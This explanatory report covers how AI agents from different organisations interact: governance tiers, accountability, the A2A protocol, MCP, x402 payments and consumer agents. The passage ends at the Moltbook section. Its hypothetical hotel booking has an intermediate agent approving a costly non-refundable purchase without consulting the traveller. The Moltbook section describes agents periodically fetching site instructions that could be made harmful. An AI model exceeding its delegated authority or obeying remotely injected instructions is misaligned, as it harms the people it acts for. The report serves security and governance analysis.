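# Decentralised interaction between AI agents on online services: deployment, security and accountability

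## What does it mean for AI agents to deal with each other without a central controller?

In decentralised interaction, AI agents from different organisations deal with each other directly, and no single party controls all the agents or sees all the records. For example, a company's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent, or a person's AI assistant might book a table through a restaurant's agent. Businesses have linked their computers for decades, but mostly through fixed message formats that engineers on both sides agreed on beforehand. AI agents can make requests of each other in ordinary language and work out their steps as they go, so the people who deploy them often cannot list in advance what they will do.

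### The parties

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment interface, observes the result, and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, does not count a system without this loop as an agent. A program called the harness runs the loop and turns the model's text into actions. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until someone consents.

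*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes agents from chatbots and conventional software. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts directly on outside systems such as a flight-booking site. It can also adapt to a task that its user has only half specified, while conventional software needs exact instructions. That flexibility makes delegation worthwhile, but the agent may fill in the missing details wrongly.

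The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "user" more broadly, for whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that consults a specialist medical agent becomes that agent's user. When agents delegate work, authority passes from the principal to one agent and then to others, forming a delegation chain. An agent far down the chain may have software as its user and a principal several steps away.

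A service provider is an organisation that runs an online service and either deploys agents on it or admits other parties' agents to it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) splits these roles, using "deployer" for the body that operates an AI system and offers it to users, and "provider" for whoever maintains a tool or site that the agent visits. A hotel chain that runs its own booking agent and opens it to outside assistants is both a deployer and a provider. For an outside assistant, the hotel's agent is the counterparty agent, meaning the agent it deals with that someone else runs.

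### Control and supervision are different things

Discussions of autonomous agents tend to confuse decentralisation, which concerns who controls the agents and holds the records, with supervision, which concerns how often a person approves or reviews an action.

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023) defines centralisation as a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from some function of the internet. It distinguishes this from reliance on a single machine or cable whose failure stops a service. Spreading the work over many machines removes that weakness but does not change who controls the system, so a company that runs a thousand agents in ten data centres still has a centralised system. The definition also covers observation. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a deployer can generally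 see everything its agent outputs, while a tool's provider sees only what reaches that tool. When agents from several organisations work on one task, each organisation holds only part of the record.

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and feedback while the agent leads, and may be unable to take direct control. An approver gives or withholds consent, and an observer watches. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level regardless of the agent's abilities, and can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unattended. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects other scales that grade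 autonomy by task performance or by the agent's own role. At least one of them ties autonomy to how general the system's abilities are. The user-role scale is the better guide to supervision, but the "user" may itself be an AI, so an agent that seeks approval at every step may be seeking it from another agent, possibly with no person watching.

Decentralisation and autonomy can occur separately. Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, has tried out agents that detect unplanned network outages and move critical applications to healthy hardware by themselves. Reid and colleagues class this as a system under one organisation's governance. Control is fully central, but there is little human involvement. If instead two firms' agents negotiate a supply contract and a manager on each side must approve every offer, humans are closely involved but nobody controls both agents or sees both firms'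 records.

The difference affects which remedies work, because adding approval prompts will not show a provider what happened inside its counterparty's systems, and putting every agent under one owner will not ensure that anyone monitors them.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

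| Tier | Who runs the agents | Who can impose controls | What trust rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs them all | That organisation, over the whole system | Provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from |
| Federated governance | Several organisations each run their own, under one agreed set of rules | Each organisation over its own agents; the shared framework over what passes between them | Mediation: the framework stands between the parties |
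| Open environments | Parties with no common governing body | Each organisation over its own agents; beyond that, only collective action | Verification, or there is no trust |

Under singular governance, the organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions without being bound by anyone else's rules. This is true even when an outside vendor runs the underlying model, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its vendor as joint deployers of one agent.

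Federated governance needs an agreement on matters such as obligations, disputes and liability, and shared infrastructure such as message formats and identity systems. The participants may write the rules together. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. Alternatively, a single intermediary may dictate the terms, as Amazon does for retailers whose automated pricing systems compete on its marketplace.

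Nottingham warns that federation alone does not keep power dispersed, and gives email as an example. Anyone may run a mail server, but fighting spam made the job so burdensome that many users left it to large providers. If a large provider rejects a small one's mail, the small one has little recourse. A federation of agents could likewise have many owners in name while one company decides who takes part.

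Reid and colleagues advise organisations in an open environment to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first, because good conduct takes many interactions to establish and an adversary can fake it. An organisation can limit its agent's tools and tasks so that a hostile counterparty can do little damage. Or it can keep a general-purpose agent and join what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, in which independent parties voluntarily adopt common standards and use public infrastructure, such as identity registries, to check one another. Reid and colleagues describe most of that infrastructure as immature.

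They also say that an organisation's deployment decisions, not its technical capability, determine its tier. But they caution that a company may build a customer-service agent for human customers and believe that it governs the whole system. If a customer then uses an AI browser or a personal agent to talk to the company's agent, the system includes an agent that the company does not control. The arrangement is federated if the customer has accepted terms of use and can be relied on to keep them, and open if the customer is unknown or unreliable. Decentralised interaction covers both tiers, and a provider can end up in either without planning to or changing its own system.

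### What a provider gains and gives up

The most obvious advantage of decentralised interaction is that an agent can deal with any compatible counterparty, which gives it access to customers and suppliers far beyond its own provider's platform. In *Agent-OSI*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a technical architecture for such dealings. They observe that most current systems tie the discovery of other agents, the use of tools and billing to one provider's software. Linking two companies' agents then takes custom engineering, which does not scale. Common communication protocols and machine-readable descriptions of what each agent can do would remove much of that work. Xu and colleagues also want agents to keep their identifiers when they change provider, since a business whose agents have only a platform's own identifiers cannot easily leave. Nottingham argues more generally that when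 a platform has no suitable substitute, its owner gains the power to abuse its position and can stop others from launching new applications without permission.

Against this stands a loss of control that no contract fully restores. Reid and colleagues list what goes at the organisational boundary:

- The provider can no longer change or stop every agent in the system.
- It cannot inspect the counterparty's design, configuration or running state, and its own logs end where the other organisation's begin.
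- It cannot by itself reverse a commitment or recall data that has crossed over. Recourse runs through cooperation, contract or the courts, at human speed.

Testing is also harder, because a provider that wants to test the whole system before launch has to build imitation counterparties and hope that they resemble the real ones. Xu and colleagues accept that providers move from "trust the platform" to "verify the counterparty", so each provider takes on checks the platform used to perform. Nottingham, who is critical of gatekeepers, grants that a central body can make oversight easier, because the public has limited attention and can direct it at one place.

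Much of what Xu and colleagues hope for comes from common standards, which a federation can adopt while keeping a body that settles disputes and expels offenders. Only dealing with strangers requires an open environment. A provider that wants easier integration therefore has a weaker reason to join an open environment than the technical literature sometimes implies. But if one company mediates the federation, providers again depend on a single platform.

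### Accountability, causation and liability

When control is divided, it becomes less obvious who must answer for a bad result. The usual definition of accountability comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens also argues that transparency is not enough, so a provider that publishes its agents' logs does not become accountable if no particular body examines them.

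For AI agents, accountability means that an identifiable party has a duty to explain what an agent did and to bear consequences for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) explores how software agents might themselves give and demand accounts. In its imagined earthquake relief effort, an operator questions a supply robot about a late delivery, learns that it followed a rule about when to request fresh maps, and changes the rule. Such an exchange can improve a system, but it does not impose consequences in Bovens's sense, and Reid and colleagues point out that an AI cannot be sanctioned as an employee can. Chan, Wei and colleagues therefore suggest that each agent should have at least one human who can answer for its actions.

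Causal responsibility is a much weaker notion. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) holds that an actor is causally responsible for an event if its contribution, even a minor one, was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed to produce the event. Software can meet this test, as can the weather. Many people meet it without owing anyone an explanation. Cranefield and Oren borrow the example of a bus passenger who leaves a seat empty between two strangers, who meet as a result and later marry.

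Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for liability, and since no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, they note that liability has to fall on people or institutions. Liability is narrower than accountability, because a manager may have to justify a failure to a board or a regulator even when no court would award damages. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) concedes that the case for relying on liability alone is partly right, since liability gives firms a reason to take care. But liability applies only after the harm. Unless the firm has responded to that risk by setting up preventive controls and a way to preserve evidence before the agent acts, a court may punish the deployer even though nobody could stop the action or reconstruct it.

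### A hotel booking

In a hypothetical case, a traveller asks an AI assistant to book a refundable hotel room for less than 600 euros. The assistant's provider uses another company's search agent, which passes the job to a hotel chain's booking agent. A payment service then charges 900 euros for a non-refundable room.

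## How do agents from different services find, instruct and pay one another?

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that gives companies an agreed way to connect agents that have never dealt with each other. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), explains that the protocol treats every counterparty as opaque. An agent that hands over a job sees a description of the other agent, an identifier for the job and progress reports, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

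In A2A, the client is the agent or application that makes a request, and the server is the agent that does the work. One agent can be both, for example when it takes a job from an assistant and passes part of it to an airline's agent.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), set up in 1996, made an earlier attempt. Its standards labelled each message by its purpose, such as "request", "propose" or "refuse", and provided a directory where agents advertised their services. FIPA defined the labels in formal logic, in terms of what the sender believed and intended. Researchers built platforms on these standards, but FIPA never got the commercial support it hoped for. A2A is less ambitious about defining meaning. It fixes the format of messages and the stages of a job, and relies on the agents to interpret the content.

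### The agent card

An exchange begins with the agent card, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every server to make available. The card is usually a file called agent-card.json at a fixed location on the server's web domain. It contains a name, a description, a version number, a list of skills and an ordered list of addresses, each with the communication format it accepts. The client uses the first address whose format it supports.

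Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data format, marks which fields a card must have. The provider field is optional, so a valid card can omit the organisation that runs the agent. Each skill must have a name, a description and keywords, and may include sample requests. The card has no standard field for a price or terms of sale.

A provider may sign its card cryptographically, which lets a client check that nobody has altered it. The client must also know whose key made the signature. The signature can include a link to the key, but an impostor can supply a link too, so the specification also lets clients keep their own store of keys from providers they trust. A server may offer authenticated clients a fuller card, perhaps listing extra skills.

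### Authentication

The card also sets out how a client must identify itself. A2A supports five methods: an API key, standard web authentication such as a password or token, the OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect login systems, and mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates. The client obtains its credentials outside A2A and attaches them to every request. The server must authenticate each request, but it applies its own policy to decide what the client may do.

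Arranging access to another company's agent happens outside A2A and can take the most work. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, explains that under the usual OAuth arrangement someone has to register the client with the partner, exchange a secret and manage it, once per partner and per agent. An agent can therefore read an unfamiliar agent's card within a second and still be unable to use the service until people at both companies have made these arrangements. A draft internet standard would remove the registration step by letting a client identify itself with a web address that it controls.

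### From message to task

Once the client has credentials, it sends a message of one or more parts, which can be text, files, links to files or structured data. The server may answer a simple question with a message. For longer jobs, it creates a task, A2A's record of a job, and assigns it an identifier.

By default, the client then waits until the task finishes or pauses, though it can ask for an immediate reply and check back later. The specification's section on execution modes makes waiting the default, but its summary of the operation requires an immediate return. Google Cloud and Ghumare describe waiting as the default, and Ghumare says this surprises almost everyone building their first client.

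A task can be in one of nine states:

| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the request | Yes |
| Working | The agent is processing it | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Yes, after a reply |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Yes, once it has one |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | No |
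| Failed | The task ended in an error | No |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | No |
| Rejected | The agent declined to do it | No |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Unclear |

An agent uses the input-required state when a request leaves out ordinary details. In the specification's example, a client asks an agent to book a flight, the agent pauses to ask for the departure and destination cities, and the client replies in a new message with the same task identifier.

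An agent puts a task into the authorisation-required state when it lacks a credential, such as a token for another company's system, or needs a person's approval before doing something destructive. It normally has to explain what it needs in a status message. The client can then meet the request, negotiate, refuse, or ask another person or agent. If the client is working on a task for someone else, it can put its own task into the same state, which passes the request up the delegation chain, possibly as far as a person. The specification recommends sending any credential straight to the agent that needs it, because if it were passed down the chain, every agent along the way could read it.

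Version 1.0 does not define what an approval covers. AGNTCY quotes a later working draft that explicitly leaves an approval's scope, duration and means of revocation outside the protocol. The draft also forbids agents to assume that a credential obtained for one step authorises later messages on the same task. Version 1.0 lacks that warning, so developers who work from the released text may not realise that they have to settle these matters themselves.

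### Returning the result

While the agent works, the client can ask for updates at intervals, hold a connection open, or register a web address for the server to notify. The server delivers the result as an artifact, such as a document or a set of data, and marks the task as completed. The server alone decides that the task is complete, since A2A has no step for the client to inspect and accept the work.

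Messages are less dependable than artifacts. The A2A Protocol specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information, and it lets the server decide which ones to keep in the task's history. Messages sent before the task was created may be missing from that history. A client that wants evidence of what the other side promised should keep its own copy of the messages.

### How MCP differs

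The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server lists tools, each with a name, description and input format, and the agent calls one by name. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical connection between an agent and its tools and A2A as the horizontal one between agents. Many systems use both. A hotel's booking agent could receive a request through A2A and then check room availability through MCP.

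Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, use a more practical test based on who decides what the answer means. In their account, the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, while an agent answering the caller's question chooses which data to combine and how to define the terms.

The choice between MCP and A2A affects how much control the caller keeps. AGNTCY points out that an MCP request includes the name of the tool, so a security policy can allow a room search and block a purchase. An A2A request has no standard field for the skill the client wants, so the server infers it from the message. A filter between the two agents would therefore have to interpret free text.

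The Agentic AI Foundation's *56 things we learned from MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru* reports that MCP's latest release candidate also moves towards stateless operation, in which servers do not retain information between calls, whereas A2A is built around tasks that may last for hours. For a routine purchase with known options, an MCP tool with fixed fields for price and cancellation terms would give the buyer more control than a conversation between two agents. A2A is more useful where the request needs interpretation or negotiation.

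### Three ways to arrange discovery

A2A specifies where a company should publish its card, but a client needs to know the company's domain before it can look there. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an early draft for an internet standard, distinguishes between discovery before a task, which uses settings that someone has already entered, and discovery during a task, when an agent searches for help with a need that has just arisen. For such searches, A2A Protocol's *agent discovery* page suggests company catalogues and public marketplaces, but A2A defines no standard way to query them. A2A also does not standardise what skills mean. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, matching a job to an agent therefore takes either a language model's judgement or a routing table that the developer maintains.

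**A platform's own directory** is the simplest arrangement. One operator lists the agents, sets the conditions of entry and can remove an agent that misbehaves, so every listed company depends on that operator. Eon's assistant works roughly this way. A customer's administrator enters an agent's address and credentials, the software imports the skills from the agent's card, and the assistant can then send the agent the next suitable question. Eon's engineers found that they also needed a switch to separate agents the assistant may choose by itself from agents it may use only when a person names them. A platform has to decide separately whether to admit an agent and whether to send it work automatically.

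**A federation of registries** spreads that role over several operators. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft standard under which each domain publishes one catalogue of its agents and tools for registries and agents to read. A hotel chain could then appear in many registries without applying to each one separately. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* suggests an earlier step, a short entry in the domain name system that gives a client the agent's location and protocol. The client would then get the details from the agent card. These proposals make entries portable, but the registries would still need common rules on who may vouch for an agent and on what happens when one registry removes an agent that others still list. If most clients search only the largest registry, the federation will resemble a platform, much as Nottingham warns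 with the example of email.

An open network has no single authority, or trust anchor, that every participant accepts. Xu and colleagues designed Agent-OSI for this setting. It is named after the OSI model, which divides computer networking into layers, and it likewise separates functions such as messaging, identity and payment. An agent uses a cryptographic key to prove that it controls its portable identifier, and a counterparty can check the proof without consulting a central registry.

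Such a proof does not show that an agent is honest, since a fraudulent hotel can hold a valid key. According to AGNTCY, its signed badges show who published an agent's description, but each recipient must decide whether to trust the issuer. Some designs add reputation records on a shared ledger to help recipients decide. Of the three, an open network therefore makes it hardest to keep out or remove any company, including a dishonest one.

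### Paying over the web with x402

A2A does not handle payment. For this step, Agent-OSI turns to x402, a protocol introduced by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in 2025. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's HTTP standard has reserved since the 1990s but which websites rarely used. A purchase goes as follows:

1. The client requests something that costs money, such as a data lookup.
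2. The server replies with code 402 and payment terms that software can read, including the amount, the currency and the receiving address.
3. The client's wallet software signs a payment on those terms, and the client repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually through an intermediary called a facilitator.
5. The server delivers what the client asked for.

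The client needs no account with the seller and no card number. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. This arrangement suits small, frequent purchases between strangers, for which opening an account would cost more than the goods. The client and seller still rely on central parties, namely the stablecoin's issuer and often the facilitator.

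The scheme is less suited to booking a hotel room. Once the transfer has settled, a refund requires a new payment from the seller, and x402 has no equivalent of the chargeback through which a card issuer can reverse a disputed sale. The signature also shows only that the wallet approved the amount, not that its owner wanted the purchase. Other schemes address this with signed purchase authorisations.

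### The hotel booking under A2A

In the hotel case, the traveller's assistant is the first client. Its provider has already arranged access to the search company's agent, so the assistant reads that agent's card, authenticates and sends a message asking for a refundable room for less than 600 euros. The search agent creates a task and then becomes a client itself. It finds the hotel chain's card and sends a message to the booking agent, which creates a second task with a different identifier.

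The traveller's conditions could be lost at this handover, because the search agent writes a new message and A2A does not require it to repeat the original. If the search agent asks for "a room for two nights" and leaves out the price limit, the booking agent has no way to find it out. Microsoft (2026) describes the same difficulty in a project where its engineers had to pass conversation history between separately deployed agents. The services shared no infrastructure, so the requests had to include the context. The hotel authenticates the search company's software, but A2A has no standard field identifying the traveller it is acting for.

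Suppose the conditions do arrive, but the only room left is non-refundable and costs 900 euros. A careful booking agent would pause in the input-required or authorisation-required state and explain the problem. The search agent could pass the question to the assistant, and the assistant could ask the traveller, who would presumably refuse. But A2A does not require the booking agent to pause, and the search agent may answer the question itself. An approval from the search agent looks much the same to the hotel as one from the traveller.

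The payment service then charges 900 euros. The booking agent returns a confirmation as an artifact and marks its task as completed, and the search agent does the same. x402 could lead to the same charge, because the hotel's server would quote the price and the wallet would sign for it unless the assistant's provider had set a spending limit.

The traveller cannot undo the purchase by cancelling the task, because A2A does not allow completed tasks to be cancelled. The assistant would have to start a new task to cancel the reservation, and the hotel could point to its non-refundable terms. If the connection fails and the search agent resends its message, the hotel may book two rooms, because the specification permits servers to detect duplicate messages but does not require them to.

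Every message in this story could comply fully with A2A.

### What the parties have to add

| Matter | What A2A 1.0 carries | What it leaves to the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A card in a standard format at a known location | Registries, ranking and the choice of whom to trust |
| Identity | The client's credentials on every request | The identity of the person asking |
| Instructions | Text, files and structured data | The skill requested and the meaning of terms such as "refundable" |
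| Approval | A pause, and a way to pass the request up the chain | Who may approve, what the approval covers and when it ends |
| Results | An artifact and a final state | Checks that the result matches the request, and evidence for it |
| Records | Identifiers for messages and tasks | How long to keep them, and how to link tasks on different servers |
| Payment | Nothing | Price, settlement and refunds |

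Two of these gaps affected Eon's assistant, Buzz, which answers questions about a company's data. About twenty specialist agents run inside one service, but three kinds had to move out: those that held sensitive credentials, those that followed a different release schedule, and those that customers might build themselves. Eon could have written a private interface for each of the first two kinds. A2A was the practical choice for the customers' agents, because neither side could design an interface around software it had never seen.

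The first gap was that the remote agent did not know which user was asking, so it answered as a generic service account. The right answer can depend on the user, because a term such as "active customer" can mean different things to different teams at the same company. Eon's engineers worked around this by writing the user's identity into the context identifier, a field meant for grouping related messages. They caution that this works only because Eon controls both the client and the server. Version 1.0 advises clients not to supply their own context identifiers unless they know how the server will treat them, which they usually do not know when dealing with an unfamiliar server.

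Eon's engineers say the biggest gap is provenance, meaning information about where an answer came from, such as the data and definitions behind it. For example, someone who received only an agent's statement that tasks succeeded 41,203 times in a week could not check it. Eon wrote an extension to send the supporting details with the text. Its engineers say they would choose A2A again, although adopting it added ways for the system to fail. This is one company's account, based on the earlier version 0.3, and Eon ran most of the agents itself. Separate companies would find both gaps harder to close, because they would first have to agree on a fix.

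Companies in a dispute also need proof of what each side said. The IETF's *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), another early draft, observes that existing agent protocols authenticate the caller but provide no evidence that would stop a counterparty from later denying its statements. If the hotel's agent had described the room as refundable, the search company might have a log of the message, but the hotel could deny having sent it. The draft proposes an extension to A2A for signed messages with a stated purpose and an expiry date.

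Extensions are the official way to close such gaps. A hotel chain could publish an extension with fixed fields for the maximum price and the cancellation terms. If it marked the extension as required on its agent card, its server would have to return an error to any client that did not declare support. This would help only if travel companies adopted the same extension, and Eon's engineers found no registry where a client could look up what an unfamiliar extension means.

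## How widely are such agents deployed, and what happened on Moltbook?

By late 2026 millions of people have an AI agent, but agents run by different companies still rarely deal with each other. Most contact between organisations through agents happens when a consumer's agent visits a website built for people. The best-documented case of agents meeting freely is Moltbook, a social network for agents that launched in January 2026. Its agents mostly exchanged posts, and little was at stake commercially.

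### Backing for A2A and use of it

More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Google cited about 50 partners when it announced the protocol (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). Both figures count organisations that support the standard, not the agents they run or the tasks that pass between companies. A cloud provider that adds A2A to its platform, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft have done, can be counted as a backer even if its customers never use it.

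A2A Protocol reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. It also reports that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use the protocol to connect workflows across their products. These products come from different companies, but a business that links its Salesforce agent to its SAP agent is a customer of both companies and decides what each agent may do. Similarly, Eon runs most of the agents that its assistant calls.

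A picture caption in Rijo's article gives a much less favourable figure, with 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. The caption does not name the firms or define "use", and 22 companies are too few to represent the economy. The two figures are still compatible, because endorsing a standard takes much less work than building a product on it.

Published agent cards are a third kind of evidence. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue kept by the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that serve a card, with 2,667 skills between them. It grades 258 of the cards as conforming to version 1.0 of the specification and concludes that the format is "fragmenting faster than it is spreading".

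That verdict may be too harsh. The catalogue fails cards for, among other things, having a field called supportedInterfaces, which Rijo lists among the main fields in a version 1.0 card. Many of the cards that pass declare version 0.3, so the catalogue may be failing some up-to-date cards for not matching an older format. The total of 421 is more informative, and it is small. Several of the providers with the longest skill lists are little-known ventures that sell company records, cryptocurrency data or file conversion to other agents, some for a tenth of a cent per call. A card also shows only that an agent is available, not whether anyone has hired it.

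The best source on what companies do in practice is the industry consultations that Reid and colleagues held for their August 2026 report. They spoke to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and agent start-ups, and found that companies have several agents but rarely design them to coordinate. Coding tools are an exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Otherwise, one employee's agent may interact with another's through a shared calendar or document without anyone having planned it. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions through an explicit protocol, let alone across several companies.

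These firms give their outward-facing agents narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a fixed handbook. Some systems have a router agent that sends each query to a specialist, but usually only one agent is active at a time and the specialist receives the whole original request, so it doesn't lose the kind of conditions whose loss could spoil the hotel booking. Reid and colleagues expected start-ups to take more risks, but most of the agent start-ups they knew of were also selling tightly scoped agents. They could not say whether flexible, highly autonomous agents have a viable use in dealing with outsiders.

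These findings come from conversations with a selected group (the report thanks ten people), so they cannot be used to estimate a deployment rate, and A2A's backers may know of deployments that the group did not. But the people consulted were describing what their organisations do, which is better evidence of deployment than a list of backers.

Online advertising is one industry where agents from separate companies might soon trade routinely. A publisher's agent would offer advertising space, and an agency's agent would buy it. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for the industry, has built reference agents for both sides. Rijo notes that these agents mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries.

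### Consumer agents arrive as visitors

Individuals have adopted agents faster than companies have. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that consumers can approve an agent themselves, without going through a risk or compliance department. On 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, as CNA (October 2026) reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The figure is Meta's own and counts accounts rather than regular users.

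OpenAI unveiled a rival, Dots, at the end of September. Each Dot gets its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). OpenAI first sold Dots to its higher-paying subscribers, then on 2 December extended them to those paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Both products can work with a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

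*What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* (Manic, 2026) describes two ways these agents reach a website. They can use a connector, which is a dedicated link to the service, or open the site in a browser as a person would. The service has usually agreed to access through a connector and can identify the agent, but it may not have agreed to a browser visit or be able to identify what is making it. Muse's browsing appears to websites as the user's own activity. According to *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026), Meta's engineering post is the only part of its launch material that mentions this.

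Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, estimated that 77.4% of AI agent sessions were legitimate. It reported that 97.7% of those legitimate sessions carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) relays both figures. Arkose used its own software to decide which visitors were agents and which were legitimate, and the company profits if websites worry about the results. Even so, a high rate of non-disclosure would be expected if most agents browse through their users' accounts and few sites ask them to identify themselves.

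*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that HUMAN Security, another vendor, analysed more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025 and found that agent traffic had grown enormously but was still a tiny percentage of the total. Retail, media and travel accounted for over 95% of traffic from AI systems of all kinds. Those data predate Muse and Dots. A more recent article, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026), covers one month of requests, most of them made by two companies' agents. Most requests went to product and search pages, and fewer went to checkout. This suggests that people use agents more to look for things than to buy them, although a security firm sees only its own customers' sites and the agents it can recognise.

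### Who lets them in

Services have responded in very different ways. The Verge surveyed them in an October 2026 article, which Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length.

| Service | Treatment of visiting agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse; users report that Dots, xAI's Grok and the start-up Instinct's agent cannot use the site either |
| Delta Air Lines | Prevents agents from booking tickets for users |
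| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Keep agents out of customers' accounts, citing security |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy | Let Muse shop on their sites under partnerships with Meta |
| Shopify | Has opened its network of storefronts to agents |

Some websites probably block agents by accident. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) points out that a site's defences may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Users have also reported that Cars.com and Amtrak stopped working with their agents, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies chose this.

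Amazon's case shows how poorly the web's existing rules fit AI agents. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs, by name, which pages to avoid. According to Manic's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), Muse had no name that Amazon could list in the file, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. The courts are still deciding how far a site may enforce such a ban.

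*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a successor to robots.txt, a file called agent-permissions.json in which a site would state which actions agents may take there. The proposal assumes that many agents would comply with published rules, as the big search engines' crawlers do, and that sites could then concentrate their defences on the rest. This seems right for Meta or OpenAI, which have reputations and want partnerships. The file would not stop an agent whose operator prefers to pass as a human customer. To detect such agents, a site needs some proof of identity. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes one scheme, Web Bot Auth, in which a bot identifies itself cryptographically to each site it visits.

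Under Reid and colleagues' tiers, Walmart and Meta have a federated arrangement, because a contract governs how Muse may shop. A retailer that Muse visits through a user's browser may have no agreement with Meta. Reid and colleagues say consumer agents are already starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services, and this unplanned contact is probably more common today than the planned contact that A2A is meant to support.

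The hotel booking is therefore somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. In late 2026 the traveller's assistant would more likely open the hotel's website in a browser, perhaps logged in to the traveller's account, and fill in the form. There would be fewer agents between the traveller and the hotel, so the price limit would be less likely to get lost. But if the assistant clicked "accept" on a non-refundable room for 900 euros, the hotel's records would show that the traveller accepted it.

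### How Moltbook worked

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook in late January 2026. It looked like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to write. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software for building agents that work on a user's own device and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, as DW explains.

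To join Moltbook, a person sent their agent a link to an instruction file on the site. The agent followed the instructions to register an account and received a key, a secret string that it had to include with each post. The person then claimed the agent by publishing a code on the social network X. After that, the agent fetched new instructions from the site every few hours without prompting. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) warned that whoever controlled the site could therefore give every agent harmful instructions.

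Within days the site displayed a count of 1.5 million agents. Posts about machine consciousness, new religions and secret languages spread widely, and some commentators took them as signs that agents had begun to organise themselves.

### How much people steered the agents

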